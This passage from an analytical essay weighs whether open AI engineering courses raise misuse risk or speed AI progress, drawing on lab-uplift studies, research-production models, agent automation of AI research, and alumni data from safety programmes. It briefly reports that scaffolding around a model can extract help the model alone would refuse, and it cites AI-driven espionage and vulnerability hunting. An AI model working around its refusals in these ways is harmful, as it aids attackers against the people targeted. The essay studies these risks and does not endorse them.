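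But the laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute has also found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

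The AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with another model, Kimi K3, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), and judged that neither materially helped novices plan a biological weapon. This is weak reassurance, because the study was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Courses in AI engineering don't add much to this risk, whichever of these findings holds up. A course about AI won't get a novice through the laboratory work if AI itself can't, and if newer models can, they will also do it for people who have never taken a course. Some training in biology may matter more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The review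 adds that software built around a model can make it more capable, and can sometimes get help that the model alone would refuse to give. An AI engineer working with a biologist would therefore be more concerning than an engineer working alone.

### What AI leaves to the user

AI now supplies much of the skill that a course would have taught. It writes ordinary code, explains error messages and translates scam letters, so people who want this help with fraud have little reason to study first. But some tasks still depend on the user's own skill.

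Adapting a model is one task that takes skill. A coding agent can probably write much of a fine-tuning script, but someone still has to choose the examples and notice when the result is bad. A course helps with both. This skill is of limited use, since Hughes and colleagues found that forum members considered the open-weight models they could run themselves slower and generally much worse than the leading commercial ones. The gap seems to matter less for images, which is probably one reason deepfakes are the clearest case of misuse through fine-tuning.

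Skill can also matter for building tools that other people, or an AI system itself, can use. Guru and colleagues found that the software the most dangerous offenders had built around the model set them apart more than the number of techniques they used. This software let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Courses on agents teach students to build similar software, so this is probably the best evidence that AI engineering skill can make an offender more dangerous.

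That advantage may not last either. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that free, publicly available programs reproduce much of the same software. As with deepfakes, once one skilled person has released a tool, others need much less skill. A course then adds risk mainly by training the rare person who builds the next tool, and that person is probably talented enough to learn from a manual instead.

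People also have to judge whether an AI's output works. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, who worked on the Active Site trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The article also reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but it suggests that novices often failed to get the best answer out of the AI or to recognise it.

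Engineering courses teach testing, which would help a criminal find out whether a program works. Testing wouldn't help much with a model's answer about virology, because checking that takes knowledge of virology. Skill in checking a model's output will also matter less as models make fewer mistakes.

The added risk varies a lot between courses. A class on writing prompts adds almost nothing, since anyone can learn the same things by trying. A general introduction to training and fine-tuning adds a little, mostly through the few students who might later supply tools to others. The riskiest course would hand out finished software for imitating a particular person or running attacks unattended, because students could pass it on to people with no training.

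### Evidence about offenders' training

The training histories of people who misused AI would be the most direct evidence that courses matter, but very little of this evidence exists. In a rare example, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and used Claude to search for flaws in security products around the clock.

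These students had a degree programme, a workplace and apparently a career in mind, which is far more than an open course provides. Their case is evidence against the idea that AI has made training irrelevant, since people with a technical education were using AI to do unusually ambitious work. But Anthropic chose the case because it was notable, so we can't tell from it how common such backgrounds are among offenders.

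The deepfake and forum studies didn't establish where people had learned their skills. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members, and interviewers could ask them how they learned. Academic researchers can also get access to their archive under a licence, and could search it for the names of popular courses and for posts in which members describe how they learned. Any count of members who had taken courses would need a comparison group of programmers of similar age and background who hadn't committed crimes, because millions of people have taken an online course and many offenders may well have too.

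Aguirre and colleagues compared people with different skill levels, but they didn't test a course. Researchers could test the effect of teaching more directly by giving half of a group of novices an AI engineering course and the other half a list of free tutorials, then letting everyone use the same AI model on harmless versions of the tasks. No such trial appears to exist.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for fake intimate images, as a measure of how well safeguards work. The same prices could also be used to test whether skilled suppliers are scarce. If courses were creating new suppliers, prices should fall faster in a language that had just gained its first good course than in languages that already had several. Better software would lower prices in every language, so a general fall would not show whether teaching had any effect.

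## Whether more trained engineers speed up AI progress

A graduate who never harms anyone could still help powerful AI systems arrive sooner by taking a research job. How much sooner depends on how many graduates do research, how much of that research AI now does, and how labs turn people, chips and earlier discoveries into better models.

### How research effort becomes progress

AI models improve partly because labs train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that need less of it. Economists call the second algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the time needed to train a model of GPT-2's quality about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Such figures are rough. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mentions another analysis with an estimated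 cost saving of about 75-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with a research production function, an equation that relates the pace of discovery to what goes into it:

*dA/dt* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency, the stock of accumulated ideas. If *A* doubles, a lab needs half the computing power to reach the same result |
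| *dA/dt* | How fast *A* is rising |
| *K* | Computing power for research |
| *L* | Research labour |
| *F* | Research effort, which combines *K* and *L* |
| λ | The return to extra effort, at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work |
| φ | The effect of past discoveries on new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder than the last |
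| θ | A constant that sets the overall scale |

The simplest useful form of *F* is *K*^(1−*s*) · *L*^*s*, where *s* is the weight of labour. If a lab divides its money between people and chips in the best way, *s* equals the share of research spending that goes on people, because with any other split the lab could do better by moving money from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

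If the research workforce grows by 0.1%, from 10,000 people to 10,010, while the chips and existing ideas stay the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises by about 0.1% × λ × *s*. With low values of 0.5 for λ and a third for *s*, the increase is about 0.017%. Under this equation, ten average researchers can add at most about 0.1%, and only if λ and *s* are both 1, meaning that nobody duplicates anyone's work and computing power is no obstacle.

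Algorithms are only part of AI progress, so the effect on overall progress is smaller. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* estimates that tripling the speed of research labour would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, or 1.8 times if computing power weren't a constraint. The second figure fits with assuming that two-fifths of progress comes from the work that speeds up, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The table uses the same share.

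| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Return to extra effort (λ) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight of labour (*s*) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rise in the pace of algorithmic progress | 0.017% | 0.1% |
| Rise in the pace of overall progress | 0.007% | 0.04% |
| Time gained per year at that pace | 35 minutes | 3.5 hours |

If φ is below 1, the gain levels off over time, because a field that is slightly ahead has already used up some of the easier ideas. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which implies that 0.1% more effort eventually makes the algorithms 0.1% more efficient. At that rate of growth, 0.1% is about eight hours of algorithmic progress. That amounts to about three hours of overall progress, or one hour under the low assumption. A permanently 0.1% larger workforce would therefore make a given model arrive roughly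 one to three hours earlier, leaving aside any help that better AI gives to research.

Those hours are for average researchers, and a new graduate probably contributes less at first. The labs are also already growing quickly without another course. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at frontier labs doubles or triples each year. At that pace, the labs add 0.1% to their workforce every eight to thirteen hours.

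### People or computing power

If chips limit AI progress more than the number of researchers does, extra researchers mostly wait to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labs can substitute computing power for researchers, looking at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labs responded by buying much more computing power per employee, the two are substitutes, and a lab short of one can use more of the other. If the ratio barely changed, they are complements, and adding one helps little without the other.

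In the first version of the model, a 1% change in relative prices went with a 2.58% change in the ratio, so people and chips looked like close substitutes. The second version counted the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its best model, each of which became more expensive as models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

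Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and their headcounts included staff who do no research. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both results could be off, the second one badly.

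Later evidence suggests that both limits matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports a survey of researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally harmful, the simple form of *F* above implies a weight of about 41% for labour, reasonably close to the one-third from the salary estimate. But the answers were hypothetical, and researchers may have been reluctant to say they would give up colleagues.

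METR also spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the speed-up, and attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI in research. This counts against the strictest version of the claim that chips limit progress, because extra thinking seems to have sped progress up. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following year, but it wasn't confident about that because it had changed its mind several times during the work.

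Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives another reason to think that researchers need growing amounts of computing power. In its experiments on methods discovered between 2012 and 2023, the savings in computing power grew with model size. If that pattern holds, a clever method helps little until somebody builds a data centre large enough to exploit it. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because that was where they were looking.

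A direct experiment would settle more than another regression. A lab could randomly give some teams more people and others more chips, then compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but concede that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much they would gain from doubling their staff and how much from doubling their chips. For a small change such as 0.1%, the present evidence fits a labour weight between a third and a half. That puts the effect towards the low end of the table, unless very little research effort is wasted.

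### Which graduates count

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Under that definition, an engineer who speeds up training runs at a frontier lab does capabilities work. An engineer who adapts a finished model to sort a hospital's letters doesn't, because the adaptation improves that model at one task without improving later models.

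To judge whether someone speeds up AI progress, it is more useful to ask whether their work raises one of the terms in the equation than to look at their job title. Someone at a data supplier who writes exercises for training models may never call it research. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and if that is right, that person contributes directly. A volunteer who publishes a faster way to run experiments also contributes directly. A tester who measures whether a new model will deceive its users contributes less, though the lab may also use the test to decide what to improve.

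People at frontier labs don't always work on capabilities either. According to OpenAI's records, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area. Some of the researchers doing this work were new, and others had moved from other work. The growth sped up after a security incident in July, so it may not last.

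Most engineers who build applications affect progress, if at all, by increasing AI labs' revenue. Useful applications bring customers to the labs, and the labs spend the revenue on chips and researchers, which leads to better models and more applications. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within individual companies.

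The two routes can be compared using invented numbers. One more researcher at a lab that has 5,000 adds 0.02% to its research staff. With a labour weight of a third, that is 0.0067% more research effort. An application builder whose product pays the lab $200,000 a year adds 0.001% to a budget of $20 billion. On those figures, seven builders contribute about as much as one researcher. There are far more builders than researchers, so their combined effect could easily be larger.

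But the lab may spend half of the $200,000 on running the model for the customer. If nine-tenths of the customers would have bought a similar product from somebody else, only $10,000 is new money for research, and it would take about 130 builders to match the researcher. The estimate of the researcher's effect should also be lower, because the lab might have hired someone nearly as good. An engineer who builds on an open-weight model and runs it on the hospital's own computers may pay the labs nothing.

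Revenue may not be the right thing to count. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the labs' spending. Investors watch demand, so a dollar of new revenue could attract several dollars of funding, or none if they have already made up their minds about AI. Nobody has measured this well enough to say how much an ordinary application speeds up frontier AI progress. One builder's effect is surely small, but defenders of wide teaching would be wrong to count it as zero.

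### Two methods with roots in teaching

The calculation above treats researchers as interchangeable, but a few people have ideas that everyone else uses. If open courses produce even one such person, that person might do more for AI progress than all the other graduates. Two methods are plausible examples, because both have some connection with free teaching.

One example is ULMFiT, a method for training text classifiers. In a fast.ai lesson in late 2017, Jeremy Howard trained a network to predict the next word of film reviews, then retrained it to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. He and Sebastian Ruder, then a doctoral student, published a fuller version in January 2018. They first trained a network to predict Wikipedia text, then trained it further on the kind of text the user wanted to classify, and finally trained it to sort that text into categories. With 100 labelled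 examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

Students now learn this sequence of steps as fine-tuning. OpenAI's first GPT paper, published that June, cited ULMFiT among the closest earlier work, along with a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google, who had already trained a network to predict text and then to classify it. Another team published ELMo, a different way of reusing a language model, within weeks of ULMFiT. Several groups were converging on the idea, so without Howard's lesson the field would probably have lost a few months at most.

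The other candidate is Muon, an optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. It is connected to teaching through Andrej Karpathy's code. In early 2024 Karpathy published llm.c, a compact program that could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight high-end chips. Other programmers then competed to reach the same quality faster, according to a forum post quoted in metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*, an investor's blog. Keller Jordan started the contest, and he and several collaborators introduced Muon as part of it in autumn 2024.

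Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and keeps a running average of the changes that the ordinary training step would make. That average is usually large in a few directions and small in the rest. It can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds its size in each direction. Muon sets all these sizes to roughly 1 and applies *UV*ᵀ instead, so the network also learns from directions in which the ordinary step would barely change it. A short series of matrix multiplications does this with little enough computation to be worthwhile.

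By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records in the contest, and the training time was down to 1.43 minutes. METR classified all the records and rated Muon a breakthrough because large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. Most of the other gains came from less original work. Of the total 31-fold speed-up, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6.

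Without the contest, the idea behind Muon might well have waited another year or two, which is a larger effect than ULMFiT's. The ingredients were already public. Google researchers had described a related optimiser, Shampoo, in 2018, and a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed how a simplified Shampoo leads to nearly the same step as Muon's. But when Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed evening out the updates in a similar way in 2022, few people took it up. The contest gave Jordan a cheap, public test that made the benefit hard to dismiss.

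Such an effect can exceed the combined effect of many ordinary careers. If efficiency triples every year, a method that raises it by 10% provides about a month of algorithmic progress, whereas the 0.1% increase in the workforce provided eight hours at most. The month's lead lasts only until someone else would have found the method.

However, neither case involves a student who made a discovery after taking an open course. Howard was the teacher and had worked in machine learning for years. Jordan started from Karpathy's program, which is different from learning the subject from Karpathy's lectures. The cases are therefore better evidence about publishing good research code with a clear way to measure improvement than about teaching beginners. A course that ended with a public contest to train models faster would be closer to the Muon case than one that ended with an exam.

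Adding a large bonus for breakthroughs to the earlier calculation would also be a mistake. The equation describes the progress of the whole field, including its breakthroughs, so the average researcher's share already contains a small chance of one. A bonus makes sense only if graduates of open courses are more likely than other researchers to have such ideas. Outsiders may try things that professionals have dismissed, but two cases picked for their success can't show how often that works. The contributors to the contest spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With failed attempts included, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work.

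### When AI does much of the research

AI agents can now supply some of the labour in the research equation. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. METR described a similar trend in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

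Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The labs measure different things, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. Writing code faster doesn't speed up research much if the experiment it is for still takes a week. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR found that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast.

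AI could make each additional engineer matter less. In a small OpenAI survey that Infobae described, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. They would presumably value someone fresh from an open course even less than the mid-career engineer. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. If an agent's working day were as productive as a person's, people would supply only about 15% of the labour, and adding 0.1% more people would increase the total by 0.015%.

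That calculation assumes that the number of agents stays the same when a new researcher joins. If labs have plenty of agents and too few people who can direct them, each new researcher adds another 5.7 days of agent labour and matters nearly seven times as much as in that calculation. Human judgement still seems scarce. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with all the central ideas they named from the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with an AI agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

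Small improvements to a model also feed back into research, because the better model helps everyone else's work, which improves the next model a little more. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on an index of test results. In their calibration, this feedback alone would sustain an acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. They estimate that the actual figure was at most about 9% over the period since coding agents appeared, and probably rising.

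At 9%, the loop has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so a first gain of 1 leads to a second of 0.6, a third of 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. The one to three hours gained from a 0.1% larger workforce would become roughly three to eight. If the loop reached full strength, small early leads would keep growing instead of levelling off. In a note on the same paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming.

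The feedback multiplies whatever a person contributes, so it adds little if agents have made that contribution redundant. For most graduates of open courses, redundancy is probably the stronger effect. These courses teach people to write training code, run experiments and fix errors, tasks that labs increasingly give to agents. People who can choose a promising direction or notice that an impressive result is wrong become more important. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists research judgement, software quality and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses. An introductory course begins to teach these skills, but people learn most of them through years of practice beside good researchers.

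A beginner who starts today may not have those years. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). March 2028 is 15 months away, and fast.ai expects its students to have a year of coding experience before the first lesson. If OpenAI comes close to its target, most beginners who enrol now will reach the job market too late to speed up frontier research much. Experienced programmers who need only a few weeks of extra training could still arrive in time.

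## Whether teaching safety changes what students go on to do

A course that adds people to capabilities work might offset that by moving others into safety work. Several selective programmes that aim to produce safety researchers publish what their graduates do next. But most of those graduates were interested in AI safety before they applied, so their careers are weak evidence of how a safety lesson would affect the million people who take an open course.

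### ARENA and TARA

ARENA's eighth course ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026. It drew 571 applications, and 26 of the 27 people who started it finished. ARENA advertised mainly where people interested in AI safety would look. It then tested applicants' coding, interviewed them, and chose those with the ability and inclination for safety work.

Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to about 6.4 for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). These ratings measure confidence, and ARENA didn't repeat the coding test at the end, but five weeks of full-time practice with expert help probably taught participants a lot. Frontier labs also use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, so some of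 what participants learned would be useful in either safety or capabilities work.

On the last day of the ARENA course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all agreed before the course began. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, but ARENA credits itself with starting only two of these, and the outcomes of those two were not yet known. Eight more were applying for safety jobs, five planned to apply, and one intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. Eight of the 26 had come to the course from safety jobs or fellowships.

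The course may have strengthened participants' commitment to AI safety. Their average confidence that the field was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with a rise of 0.4 in the previous course. Eighteen said their career goals had shifted at least partly, though this could include people who moved from one branch of safety research to another.

TARA, a less selective course than ARENA, taught part of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne between March and May 2025. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants without interviewing them, while ARENA accepted about one in 20. Nineteen finished, and on average they put their chance of completing the curriculum alone at 42%. Fifteen said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before the course, and one was less motivated, mainly because the material was hard.

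Three TARA participants then got part-time safety jobs because of their course projects, and a fourth accepted a place on a research programme. This is better evidence that teaching changes what students do than ARENA's six jobs, because the course came first. But it covers only four people and comes from a report that is also a request for funding. The participants had also volunteered to give up 14 Saturdays and put down a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, so they were already interested in the subject.

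### What MATS alumni do

MATS has taught more people and followed them for longer. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control (limiting the damage if alignment fails), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% said they worked on capabilities.

One of the 72 people who replied, or 1.4%, said they were doing capabilities work. MATS originally reported five people, or 7%, but two of them hadn't completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and two others replied after the data were collected. Including those two late replies would raise the figure to 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because it would still exclude other late replies.

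The larger uncertainty concerns the 54% who didn't answer. People who feel that a programme launched their career have more reason to fill in its survey than people who left the field (opt-in bias). For example, if 60 of 100 alumni do safety work, and 36 of those 60 reply along with 10 of the other 40, the response rate is 46% and 78% of respondents do safety work. MATS got the same two figures, but the true share in this example is 60%.

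In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's essay on capacity-building, a commenter who referred to MATS graduates as "our alumni" wrote that long-term career data showed eight of them in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, compared with 56 to one in the 2024 survey. The commenter didn't give the counts or explain how jobs were classified, so it is hard to know why the ratios differ. The later data may include graduates who didn't answer the survey, since MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every graduate worked. Alumni may also have moved into capabilities work as the labs grew.

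MATS received 123 replies to a survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of them, but the published figures contradict each other. According to the written summary, "50–80%+" of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but in the table beside it the share is between 83% and 100% for every cohort. In the same table, between half and all of each cohort are listed as being at a frontier lab.

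The table's percentages imply that about 101 of the 106 people were at safety organisations and about 86 were at frontier labs, so at least 81 must be in both columns. Very few of them can have had two employers, so either the labs count as safety organisations or the data were miscoded. According to the summary, alumni credited MATS with direct skill development less often than with connections and credentials. But in the table, greater skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30.

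MATS warns that the respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and sensibly treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. But the results are little help in estimating how many alumni do capabilities work, because those alumni are among the least likely to reply.

### When a frontier-lab job is safety work

The double counting reflects the difficulty of separating safety work from capabilities work. Frontier labs employ many safety researchers, and the same person may do both, a problem Kidd discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. In 2024, MATS let alumni choose their own category, and those on safety teams at the labs generally chose alignment, though some also ticked capabilities.

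MATS published the job descriptions of the three alumni who ticked "capabilities", and these descriptions show how much depends on the rule. The table adds a fourth alumnus, who was about to join an Anthropic team that studies "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. Pretraining is a model's initial training.

| Job | Alumnus's own category | If every frontier-lab job counts as capabilities work | If the main result of the work decides |
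|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining team at Anthropic | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic | Capabilities | Capabilities | Depends on how the person's time is split |
| Start-ups intended to boost AI safety | Capabilities | Not capabilities | Probably safety |
| Model organisms team at Anthropic | Presumably alignment | Capabilities | Safety |

Knowing that someone works at an AI lab or on a safety team is not enough to tell whether their work advances safety or capabilities. Someone who finds out how a model comes to deceive its users is doing safety work, even if an AI lab employs them. But a safety team's work can also advance capabilities, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, and the revenue pays for the next model. For example, ARENA teaches reinforcement learning from human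 feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, as the dominant alignment method, and the same method helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

The rule for classifying jobs could easily affect these surveys' results more than anything else. If the 2025 table is right about who works at a frontier lab, the share of respondents in capabilities work could be anything from almost none to 81%, depending on how MATS classified those jobs. A more useful survey would ask respondents for their employer, their team and roughly how they divide their working week, then publish all three. It would also need to be repeated, since people change teams.

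### Experiments on ethics and conduct

Most people who take an open course haven't asked for a lesson on safety, so the results from MATS and ARENA are a poor guide to how they would respond to one. Research on ethics teaching is more relevant because it includes students who signed up for something else. The most informative experiment in that research looked at students' lunch choices.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers compared what students bought on campus before and after the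 class, using 13,642 purchases by the 495 students who paid with their student cards.

Among purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in purchases, while his two co-authors had expected a substantial one, so the team had less incentive than most to find a particular answer.

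The researchers also sent every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group about 10% of the vouchers used went on meals without meat. Only a third of students used theirs, so this test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. A more serious weakness is that all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Another is that assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, although meat made up almost the same share of each group's purchases beforehand.

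*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) repeated the experiment with teaching assistants whose diets varied. Among the 113 students with usable records, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases. A short class can therefore change what some people do, even when they signed up for a general philosophy course.

How long the change lasts is less clear. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in economics classes at Occidental College, where students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A study that followed students for three years after a similar lesson on climate found that meat's share fell by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of rising again.

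There are good reasons to expect a lesson on AI safety to change behavior less than a lesson on eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because it was likely to work: students choose a meal several times a day, the connection with the lesson is obvious, and many were already thinking of eating less meat. An AI engineer chooses a job every few years and may find that safety researchers disagree about whether to join a frontier lab. Turning down a lab may also mean losing a great deal of money, while a student who gives up meat can simply eat something else.

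The charity half of the first experiment may be the closer comparison, because it asked students to make a financial sacrifice. Students who had read that they should give money away instead of spending it on luxuries were no more critical of luxury spending than those who hadn't, and were less likely to say they planned to avoid it. The lesson may have irritated them or made them realise how much they would have to give up. Either reaction also seems possible in a student who has just learned why a well-paid job might be harmful.

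### Codes of ethics and job searches

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its professional code of ethics as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code has any effect. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine joining a company as lead developer, and gave them 11 dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect. Roughly half first read a short version of the ACM code, while the others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

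The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. This is good evidence that showing people a list of principles does little. It is weaker evidence about courses, because nobody taught or discussed the code, and because about 30 students in each group is too few to detect an effect as small as the one on meat.

A news story may have worked better. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Of the 105 professionals, 42 had been willing, and only one mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions with well-known cases could teach effectively. But they didn't choose who knew the story,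 and students who follow such news may already care more about these questions. An instructor who tries this with AI misuse also has to avoid the attention hazard that Bostrom described, by focusing on the consequences of a case rather than the method.

People may say one thing about a dilemma and do another when they need a job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from universities that required some teaching in ethics. They ranked pay as the most important of six factors in a job and ethical concerns as the least important. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

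The survey then showed respondents any conflict between their stated concerns and their applications. Of those who were worried about a practice and had applied to a company linked to it, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. Many replied that the company would just hire someone else, which is sometimes true but is also convenient for an applicant to believe. Others were desperate for work, including one who wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

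Students also underestimated how much their peers cared. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, they guessed that only 1% of people in their field felt the same way. A class discussion could correct that mistake with little effort, and some students might find it easier to act on a concern if they knew others shared it.

None of this shows that ethics classes fail, because there was no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, who might have cared even less. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to be representative, and they think ethics teaching probably has the most effect when students have real alternatives. For AI, that would mean enough safety jobs for the people who want them, and Kidd had already worried about a shortage of those jobs.

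### Safety and ethics units in ordinary courses

Teachers have begun to add safety to technical courses, and several have evaluated the results, mostly by asking students how much they think they learned. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course at a Japanese university that begins with machine learning and ends with groups planning how to test a system for a particular risk. Of 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end. One project later became a workshop paper at a leading machine learning conference, though this may reflect a student's talent more than the effect of the course.

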